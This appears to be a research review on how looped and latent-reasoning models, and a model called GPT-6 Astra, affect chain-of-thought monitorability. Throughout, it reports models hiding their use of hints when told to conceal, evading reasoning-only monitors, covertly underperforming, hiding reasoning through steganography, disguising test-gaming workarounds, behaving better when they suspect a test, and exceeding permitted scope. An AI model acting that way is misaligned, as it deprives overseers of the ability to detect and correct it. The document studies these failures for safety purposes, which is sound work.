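The direct-answer model's results limit that conclusion. The model does no intermediate reasoning, in words or vectors, yet the activation monitor scored 0.91 and 0.94 on it. The monitor was probably detecting whether the model had worked out the answer or copied it, which is detectable when the model answers. A plan that develops over many vectors might not be detectable at that point. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted the monitors to the reasoning itself, the monitors could still partly detect reliance on arithmetic, but scores on common-sense questions were generally lower.

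*Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes a case closer to the one overseers fear, in which Coconut-style models reasoned in a misaligned way while more than 91% of their outputs looked moral. Simple classifiers detected the misalignment in the vectors without decoding them, but these classifiers also needed examples of the behaviour to learn from. Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some of a latent model's vectors for monitoring and training them directly for that purpose. They leave open whether reliance on a hint would still be detectable in the vectors after reinforcement learning.

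## Looped transformers and the Ouro tests

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which adds serial depth at a single token position, whereas Coconut adds depth by passing a vector from one position to the next. The looped design, also known as recurrent depth, drew wide attention in September 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had used it in part of GPT-6 Astra and that safety experts feared it would make reasoning harder to monitor.

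The three-layer toy transformer that repeatedly squared a number had to write "561" before it could reach 281. If it ran its layers twice before writing, it would reach 281 without writing "561".

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a real model of this kind, called Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two opening layers (P) prepare the input, four core layers (R) run as many times as the user chooses, and two closing layers (C) predict the next token:

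- e = P(input)
- s₀ = random noise
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), repeated for i = 1 to r
- next-token probabilities = C(sᵣ)

The core receives the prepared input e again on every loop, so information about the question remains available throughout. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

During training, the number of loops varied at random, with an average of 32, so that the model would work with many different numbers of loops. An earlier training run failed because the core learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and the model predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. A looped model therefore doesn't necessarily use its capacity for deeper computation.

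### Loops and token positions

After writing a token, Huginn normally discards the loop state and starts the next token from fresh noise. Later tokens can still read the KV cache, but each loop reads only what the same loop stored at earlier positions. A result from the last loop can therefore reach the first loop of a later token only through the written token, so the loop count limits how many serial steps the model can take without passing a result through written text. Coconut has no such limit because it can keep adding vectors. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls looping a "vertical" chain of thought because it leaves the length of the sequence unchanged.

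Some ways of saving compute or memory remove the cap. Geiping and colleagues showed that Huginn can start each token from the previous token's final state instead of noise, which saves one or two loops per token. They also limited the cache to a few slots that later loops overwrite. With four slots and 32 loops, the first loop at a new token reads what the 29th loop stored at earlier tokens. In both cases, an early loop receives a late loop's result from an earlier token without it passing through the text, so unwritten depth can build up from token to token.

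### What extra loops buy

The table shows Huginn's accuracy at different loop counts. SciQ mostly tests recall of science facts, and ARC-Challenge contains harder science questions. The last column comes from *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, in which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told Huginn to give only the final answer.

| Loops | SciQ | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K, no written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.8 | 23.0 | 3.1 |
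| 8 | 91.5 | 32.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 93.6 | 34.4 | 4.8 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 38.2 | 4.9 |

Increasing the number of loops to 256 did not raise the GSM8K score further. When Huginn could write out its steps, it scored 34.8% with 32 loops and 0% with one. The additional loops greatly improved its written reasoning but did not come close to replacing it.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of total depth. On that pattern, going from 6 loops to 12 would add about as much accuracy as going from 3 to 6. Huginn is an early model with modest training. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) has since used looping to try to close the gap with written reasoning.

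### Attempts to decode the loops

Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside Huginn's loops. They used short arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where a model working step by step should reach 6 before 7. They decoded the internal state at each loop and tracked the ranks of the two numbers. Both ranks rose quickly in the first few loops, with 7 above 6. Around the sixth loop the order reversed in most examples, and they could not explain why. They concluded that there is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in the loops.

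The tokens they could read depended heavily on the tool they used. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while passing the same state through Huginn's own closing layers gave digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the closing layers gave words like "answer" and "clarification". An overseer who used the wrong tool for a layer could conclude that the layer held nothing relevant.

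This is weak evidence about looped models in general. Huginn got only 19% of these sums right, and the tracking test used just 67 questions, all of which Huginn had answered correctly. Lu and colleagues also did not swap states between questions, which is the test that linked the dots to the answers in DeepSeek V3.

Classifiers trained on the loops can also mislead in the other direction. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Classifiers detected the leak perfectly at every loop, but so did classifiers given only the input embeddings and classifiers trained on the model before reinforcement learning. The result therefore doesn't show what the loops had computed.

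### How Ouro works

Ouro, a family of models from ByteDance and several universities, is better suited to testing chain-of-thought monitoring than Huginn, which reasons too poorly for a useful test. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model loops its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers. The researchers began training with eight loops but cut the number to four because the loss became unstable.

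Ouro predicts the next token after every loop, and a small component called the exit gate gives the probability of stopping there. The training loss for each token is:

Σ pₜ ℓₜ − β H(p)

Here ℓₜ is the prediction error after loop t, pₜ is the probability of stopping at that loop, and H(p), the entropy, measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. The coefficient β sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the gate would drift towards always using the last loop, because late loops would get more of the training, improve, and then receive still more probability. In a later stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only when another loop would noticeably reduce the error.

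They then fine-tuned the models on 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code, to produce "Thinking" versions that write a chain of thought. The table gives these versions' scores on AIME 2025 by loop count.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 24.3 |

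The larger model loses half its accuracy when run with eight loops instead of four. Unlike Huginn, Ouro did not learn to handle many different loop counts, and most of its training used no more than four.

Zhu and colleagues argue that looping makes reasoning more faithful, because an overseer can decode a provisional answer after every loop. They asked Ouro whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. The answer after two loops matched the answer after four only 36% of the time, which they take as a sign that the model is really reconsidering. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict Qwen3-4B-Thinking's final answer almost perfectly before its written reasoning began.

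The changes show that later loops affect the answer. But 36% agreement on a yes-or-no question is below the 50% expected by chance, so the early answers may just reflect a bias towards one response. An overseer also can't learn from a provisional "yes" why it later became "no".

### Testing Ouro's chain of thought

Varying Ouro's loop count is a cleaner test than comparing two different models because the weights stay the same. In October 2026, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang ran both Thinking versions with four, six and eight loops (*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*). They switched off early stopping, so every token went through all the loops.

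The Ouro tests used eight tasks with 50 to 192 questions each. In five, covering logic, science, engineering, health and safety, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a relevant condition, such as the user's preference or an extra piece of legal evidence. The monitor, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged this information and relied on it. On the logic task, Qwen3.8-27B and two OpenAI models all gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

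Each question came in three versions. One had no further instructions, one told the model not to reveal that it had used the information, and one warned that a monitor would check for this.

The scoring resembles Guan and colleagues' method for hints. A monitor scores 100% if it flags at least the share of successes that must be due to the added information. If that share is 75%, a monitor that flags half of the successes scores 0.50 / 0.75, or 67%. Unlike Guan and colleagues' main score, this score does not penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

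The next table shows the scores when the model was told to conceal its use of the guess and the monitor read only the chain of thought. The average covers all eight tasks.

| Task | 1.4B: 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 2.6B: 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
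| Health | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Safety | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Average | 63.4 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 59.6 |

Both models were less monitorable at eight loops than at four on the logic, science and engineering tasks, whether or not the prompt warned of a monitor. At six loops, however, the larger model was slightly easier to monitor on these tasks than at four. The smaller model became much easier to monitor on health questions as the loops increased, and monitorability stayed at 89% or above on the three tasks with an added condition.

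Without any instruction to conceal, the averages fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 71.9% for the larger. The science score still fell by about 16 points in each model, so instructions to conceal can't be the whole explanation.

For the smaller model, the overseer's score fell far more when it saw only final answers. On questions about a user's preference, when the model was not instructed to conceal anything, the score from the answer alone fell from 46% to under 3%. In one example, the answer shrank from a paragraph that mentioned the preference to a single letter, while the chain of thought still discussed the preference.

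### Why the scores fell

Neither weaker performance nor terser reasoning explains the changes in monitorability well. Chains of thought did not get consistently shorter with more loops, and neither changes in length nor changes in success rate correlated significantly with changes in monitorability. However, with only 32 comparisons, a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

Wang and colleagues give an example from the logic task, in which the model had to match five students to five chapters. With four loops, the model treated the user's guess as its target and tried to work out how to reach it without appearing to rely on it. With six, it used the guess to check its work. With eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. They chose this example to illustrate the pattern, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

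The eight-loop model may simply have been better at following the instruction to hide the guess. Copying an answer already in the prompt takes very little computation, so a model can do it with few layers and without written reasoning. The experiment therefore tests whether a model discloses a simple influence, but not the larger worry that looping could let a model work through a long plan between one written word and the next.

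Greater capability could confound any comparison of loop counts. Ouro fails almost every AIME problem with one loop and solves about half with four, so any fall in monitorability over that range could come from greater skill. Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, because average success on their questions without the added information rose by only one or two points between four loops and eight. But they ran Ouro at loop counts it was not trained for, and the larger model's monitorability fell only at eight loops, where its AIME score had halved. They don't report a comparison of three loops with four, which would stay within the training range at nearly equal accuracy.

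### Looped and ordinary models

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a different looped model that runs 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without instructions to conceal, Nanbeige's average monitorability was 81%, compared with 66% to 77% for the others. With direct instructions to conceal, it was 79%, and the others ranged from 66% to 79%.

This is some evidence that looping does not in itself make a model hard to monitor. However, the models also differ in training data and much else, and two loops is a very mild case. By contrast, a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn and others, which Wang and colleagues cite, reports that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

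Small models may also be a poor guide to how frontier models would behave. When the prompt warned Nanbeige that a monitor was checking, its average rose from 81% to 95%. The warning apparently made it write more about what it was supposed to hide, whereas a more capable model might hide it. Wang and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to larger models or other looped designs.

### Are loops just more layers?

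Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, argues that looping is much like making a model bigger, except that the layers share weights. Running Nanbeige's 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers, and as much space in the KV cache. A model that does more computation per token may write fewer tokens, but Raschka points out that scaling up an ordinary model has the same effect. For example, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. On this view, a few loops deserve the same concern as the equivalent number of extra layers.

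Looped layers may make better use of the same serial depth than separate layers do. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to evaluate long arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, a model with 12 separate layers scored 34.8%, while one with three layers looped four times scored 92.2%. Both ran 12 layers per token. Looping did not help small models memorise more facts, so it seems to help them combine what they know, which would otherwise need written steps.

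Zhu and colleagues also prove that an idealised looped transformer can tell whether two points in a network are connected, using a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the distance between them. Each loop joins shorter paths into longer ones, so paths of 1,000 steps need about ten loops. The proof assumes that every position can attend to every other, which ordinary language models do not allow.

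The other reply is that developers can raise the loop count later. An ordinary model's depth is fixed before training, and a deeper model costs more to train from the start. A looped model could do most of its training with few loops and then run with many, if its accuracy held up. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes the view that looping would be much less worrying if extra iterations brought little benefit.

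The benefit of looping seems limited so far. Ouro performs best with three to five loops. Nanbeige's developers settled on two because a third improved the model too little to be worth adding. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every loop adds delay and, with standard software, another set of entries in the KV cache. But Huginn can run with dozens of loops because its training varied the number, so Ouro's limit may come more from its training than from looping itself.

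Developers can also reduce memory use. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the last loop's cache entries while Ouro wrote its response, the cache shrank to a quarter of its size and the GSM8K score stayed at about 78.9%. But the first loop at each new token then reads results from the fourth loop at earlier tokens, as in Huginn's shared cache. Each token can therefore add three more loops to a chain of computation that never passes through the text, even though the model still runs only four loops per token.

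## GPT-6 Astra and the fall in monitorability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the news site The Information had reported that the model used recurrent depth, or looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

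OpenAI disputed that Astra reasons in neuralese, an informal term for machine reasoning that people cannot read. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to his statement. Six days after the release, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as a matter of rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

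### What "a factor of two" leaves open

Depth here means serial depth per written token. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it was 100, Astra could run the equivalent of at most 200 layers per token. A calculation that needed 1,000 layers would then take at least five forward passes, so Astra could not reason indefinitely without writing.

This reading assumes that a result can get back to the first layer only through the written token. In some memory-saving versions of Huginn and Ouro, it can get back without being written. If that were also true of Astra, the depth of unwritten computation could grow from token to token while each step stayed within Pachocki's limit. Pachocki also gives no number of loops, and he compares Astra with a model from 2023. Explaining a fall in monitorability since GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, would require knowing how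 much deeper Astra is than Sol.

Some safety researchers object to even a small amount of recurrence. Hashim reports that they want a norm against ever giving up monitorability for performance, and see Astra as the first breach of it. Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability, as Constantin points out, and OpenAI did report on it at length.

### Results by type of monitor

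OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that "GPT-6 Astra’s monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol." The comparison uses Guan and colleagues' tests and scoring method, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. In these tests, nobody asks the model to hide anything.

| Monitor | What it reads besides the prompt | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
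| Action-only | Tool calls, their results and final outputs | Higher |
| Full-context | All of the above | Lower at most lengths |

The last row matters most in practice because OpenAI monitors Astra using the full context. Astra's actions gave monitors more information than Sol's did, but not enough to make up for what its reasoning left out.

Most of the loss in monitorability comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When both models ran at medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on monitorability in almost every test environment. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of matching length, the gap mostly closed in three of the environments where it had appeared, including one with coding tasks that the model can pass only by cheating.

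In two environments, the gap remained however much Astra wrote. One environment tests whether a patient's opinion influences the model's answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern with a patient's sex in much smaller models. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor could learn more from the answers than one would expect from the reasoning.

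Wording also affected monitorability on the coding tasks. Sol tended to write that it was getting around a restriction, while Astra described the same kind of workaround as normal modular programming. OpenAI says this is consistent with Astra doing more motivated reasoning, and is not necessarily deliberate concealment.

Astra's better action-only scores are only partly reassuring. In the patient-opinion test and one other, its answers were more open about what had influenced them. In a third environment, Astra scored better because it was worse than Sol at concealing a leak of confidential figures, and OpenAI attributes two further gains to errors the monitor made about Sol.

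### When the model has a reason to hide

When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra evaded monitors that read only the chain of thought more often than Sol did. The same happened in one test where OpenAI only mentioned a monitor. Monitors that also had access to Astra's actions caught nearly all the misbehaviour in most tests. The main exception was deliberate underperformance.

That exception is where overseers most need the written reasoning. They can recognize a destructive command as misbehavior without it, but a poor score on a safety evaluation doesn't show whether the model failed honestly or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI concedes that if Astra underperformed covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

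OpenAI also looked for steganography, which here means hiding reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. It gave Astra mathematics problems to solve secretly during programming work, using problems that normally take the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a full-context monitor detected this every time. The result fits the argument from serial depth, although the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made its task easier than a real overseer's.

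OpenAI infers from this that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that don't require a chain of thought. That is too optimistic, because a model may need written reasoning for a task without needing to write the incriminating part, as Bürger and colleagues showed with benign influences. The mathematics problems could not reveal this because the long calculation was itself the forbidden activity.

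### Control over the chain of thought

Astra is also much better than earlier models at following instructions about its reasoning, an ability OpenAI calls CoT controllability. Tests of this ability pair an ordinary question with a rule for the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain relevant words. A model that can follow such rules might also be able to shape its reasoning for a monitor, though following them doesn't mean it is hiding anything.

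Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares the models at similar lengths. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, did not match lengths and measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

In one published example, Astra had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. It did so throughout, and the equations are all readable in its chain of thought. In another, it had to answer a trivia question while thinking about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The second example is less alarming than it looks, because a trivia question mainly takes recall. The model probably had no long reasoning to hide, so it could fill its chain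 of thought with whatever the user wanted.

This suggests one reason for the correlation OpenAI reports between controllability and no-CoT capability. A model that depends less on its chain of thought to get the answer can more freely write it as instructed.

### How long a problem Astra can solve in its head

To put no-CoT capability on a single scale, researchers use a time horizon. They collect problems and estimate how long each takes a skilled person, then make the model answer at once, with no written reasoning. The horizon is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. In the simplest version of the usual curve, the chance of success on a problem that takes a person *t* minutes is:

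p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of b.

AISI put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If we assume b = 1 for illustration, Sol would solve about 10% of the problems that take a person half an hour, while Astra would solve 50%. On problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, Sol would solve 50% and Astra about 90%.

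The new horizon is 8.6 times the old one, or a little over three doublings. Redwood Research earlier estimated that no-CoT horizons were doubling about once a year, so on that trend Astra would be roughly three years early.

AISI warns that contamination may have inflated the estimate. Competition problems circulate widely, and if some were in Astra's training data, the model could have recalled answers it seemed to compute. The risk is greatest for the hard problems, which affect the horizon most. Recalling the answer to a half-hour problem takes no more steps than recalling the answer to an easy one.

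Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole jump. OpenAI separately found that the set of tasks Astra can do with its reasoning switched off is "greatly expanded compared to prior models". This includes tasks where the model must immediately answer with a number, so it can't move its working into the answer or a tool call. But OpenAI gives no horizon of its own for these tasks, so the size of the real increase is uncertain.

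AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Users receive only summaries, not the raw reasoning, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI ran out of time to test monitorability on agentic tasks and makes no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

The trend extends beyond this one comparison. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from the institute's testing of frontier models that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening. Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected when it warned about this in May.

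### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra anyway

OpenAI argues that a model's alignment is the main protection against harm, that monitoring is an additional one, and that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

The monitorability results make that figure hard to interpret. If the flags depend on a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning, and that reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed some of the behaviour it was meant to flag. Evidence that doesn't rely on the chain of thought is better here. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs with Astra, compared with 36 of 100 with Sol, an improvement too large to come from Astra writing less.

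But Apollo gave its low rates little weight. In 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, Astra wrote that it thought it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. These percentages count only what the models wrote, so they could understate how often Astra suspected a test. OpenAI made a similar correction to its own card on 9 September, stressing that its measure of how often Astra reasons about graders and monitors covers only what appears in the chain of thought.

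Astra's chain of thought can still be very informative. AISI examined a set of attempts at simulated hacking exercises in which the model was especially likely to go outside the permitted targets. In every attempt, Astra considered in its written reasoning what was in scope, and it often went out of scope anyway.

### What the lifecycle study found

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He called such monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training carries over to new situations.

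Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now reason during interactions with people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. This makes the boundary between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning less clear. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

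*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, the study OpenAI published in November with Pachocki among its authors, examines causes at each stage of development. It uses no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability. The four factors divide between them:

- **Pretraining and architecture** affect no-CoT capability. Models whose base versions predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes add to this.
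- **Reinforcement learning and model-generated data** affect controllability. Both can make a model better at shaping its chain of thought.

OpenAI calls these proxies imperfect, with good reason. No-CoT capability measures what reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but models often write out their reasoning when they don't have to. Controllability measures what a model does when given a rule, which may differ from what it does without one. In Astra's case, both proxies worsened along with direct measurements of monitorability, so they at least indicated the direction of the change correctly.

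### Why better prediction means less writing

The usual measure of how well a base model predicts text is perplexity. It takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and averages the logarithms:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the loss that pretraining minimises.

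Lower perplexity should raise no-CoT capability, because training text contains many results whose working the writer left out. To predict the end of "17 × 24 = 408", a model has to do the multiplication in the forward pass, because the text contains no steps. Pretraining therefore rewards calculating without written steps, which is what no-CoT tests measure.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated across models, and argues that developers who push perplexity down are making their models harder to monitor. The correlation doesn't isolate the cause. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, often with more layers, and extra layers would help with unwritten reasoning on their own account. But the correlation and the mechanism agree, and OpenAI's study reaches the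 same conclusion.

Perplexity has also been falling unusually fast. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's internal measurements for its base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls about as much in half a year as it did from GPT-3.5 to the start of 2026.

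This weakens the objection to OpenAI's account that Astra's horizon is too far above the trend for general progress to explain. The old trend plots horizons against time, but if no-CoT horizons follow perplexity, and perplexity began falling seven times as fast, three years' worth of doublings would take about five months. This rough calculation assumes that the old relationship between perplexity and horizons still holds. It also combines perplexity that OpenAI measured on its own code with a horizon that AISI measured on mathematics.

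### Capability, architecture or training

OpenAI's account explains Astra's no-CoT capability better than it explains the rest of the decline in monitorability. Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and OpenAI notes that earlier models did not behave this way. Astra's later training, or the way a stronger base model responds to it, must have changed.

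OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure came from grading the chain of thought directly, but indirect pressure remains possible. Developers grade a model's messages and tool calls, and habits learned there could spread to its private reasoning, the blurring Pachocki describes. A reward for brevity could also shorten chains of thought, as BudgetThinker's did, without anyone judging their content. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether Astra's training included such a reward.

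Greater ability explains how a model could leave its reasoning unwritten, but ability alone doesn't easily explain why Astra does so more when a monitor is mentioned. It may have learned this from reinforcement learning, or from training text about how developers monitor chains of thought.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that the changes in controllability are "not differentially due to any architectural changes", but it does not make the same claim in the card about no-CoT capability. Recurrence would be expected to improve that capability, and some architectural changes did improve it in OpenAI's own November study. Pachocki's factor of two makes it less likely that looping played a dominant role, but no less likely that it played a substantial one. When Zhu and colleagues compared small models of equal depth, the looped one was far better at arithmetic done without written steps, so the number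 of layers a token passes through may understate the effect of looping.

The effects of architecture and general capability are also hard to separate. If looping helps a model predict text, it lowers perplexity, and a longer horizon due to looping would look like general progress on a chart of horizons against perplexity. To tell the two effects apart, OpenAI would have to train two models on the same data, one looped and one not, and compare their no-CoT horizons at equal perplexity. The system card contains no such comparison.

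Better pretraining probably accounts for much of the increase in how much reasoning Astra can do without writing it down, with an unknown share from recurrence, and later training probably accounts for much of its control over what it does write. OpenAI attributes Astra's shorter reasoning to "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing", which covers both. The proportions matter because they affect how easily the change could be reversed. If Astra is just less inclined to write out its reasoning, different training might restore the habit, and OpenAI says it is looking for ways to reverse the change in controllability. A reduced need to write it out would be much harder to reverse without making the model less capable, and every developer whose models improve would face the same problem.

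Outsiders can't measure the proportions. The cleanest check on AISI's estimate would be to give Astra newly written problems with its reasoning switched off, but OpenAI has no current plans to offer users that setting.

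## How the cases compare on unreadable serial computation

Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he did not say how he measured depth. Counting layers is a poor way to measure it, because Huginn has only eight layers but can reuse them so that each token passes through 132, and developers of new designs may disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, count units smaller than layers.

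### Counting the steps

They treat a network as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers takes two rounds of pairwise addition, so it has depth 2, and adding 4,096 numbers has depth 12.

The smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer does four multiplications at once, adds the results in two rounds and applies a function, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps, one of multiplication and two of addition. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

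Many circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any network look shallow.

The analyst then marks the points in the circuit that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point. In an ordinary model, every written token is marked, so a 10,000-token chain of thought has the opaque depth of one forward pass.

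Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted 4,490 serial steps by hand for the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the count. They also released a program that does the count in seconds, but its figures are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts.

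These figures are upper bounds, since nobody can search every possible circuit. A low bound shows that a model is shallow, but a high one may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit, so comparisons between models are unreliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They suggested that mixture-of-experts models are generally shallower than ordinary ones, but the one they tested had 28 layers and Gemma had 48. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order for two Gemma 4 models, with 21,235 for a mixture of experts and 13,750 for an ordinary model with more parameters.

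### Which outputs count as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the marking to the analyst and suggest two tests. The first is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the output. The second is whether training pushed the output towards human language.

In September 2026, Redwood Research turned the second test into fixed rules, so that a company could apply them before training a model. Redwood Research wants developers to use the result as a baseline when they judge new designs. An output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

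1. The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images as well as prose.
2. It can only be a token whose meaning came from that training, or one to which people have assigned a meaning.
3. Nobody has since changed the model so that it treats those tokens as a different kind of data.

The tags around a chain of thought pass because people decided what they mean, and the cues [answer], [continue] and [stop] pass for the same reason.

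Abstract tokens fail the second condition because they add symbols to the vocabulary that get their meaning only from training. Mixed embeddings fail it because a 70/30 blend of "so" and "then" is not a token, and nothing like it appeared in pretraining. The hidden states that Coconut feeds back into the model fail it because they can take any value. Training also adjusts these states by sending error signals from later passes back through them, which Redwood Research considers an especially likely way for a representation to lose its human meaning.

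The third condition is needed because a developer could translate each final-layer vector into a long block of English and translate it back before the next pass. Every intermediate result would then look like text, but if the text preserved the vector almost exactly, the system would work just as Coconut does.

The two groups disagree about mixed embeddings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count them as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the method involves no new training. They therefore treat Soft Thinking as having the depth of one forward pass, whereas under Redwood Research's rules its depth grows with every step.

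Engels and colleagues faced the same choice with DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that drafts a block of text all at once and revises it up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the draft and, for each position, a vector made by blending the embeddings of likely tokens. If the vectors count as unreadable, the model's depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure is normally about three times too large.)

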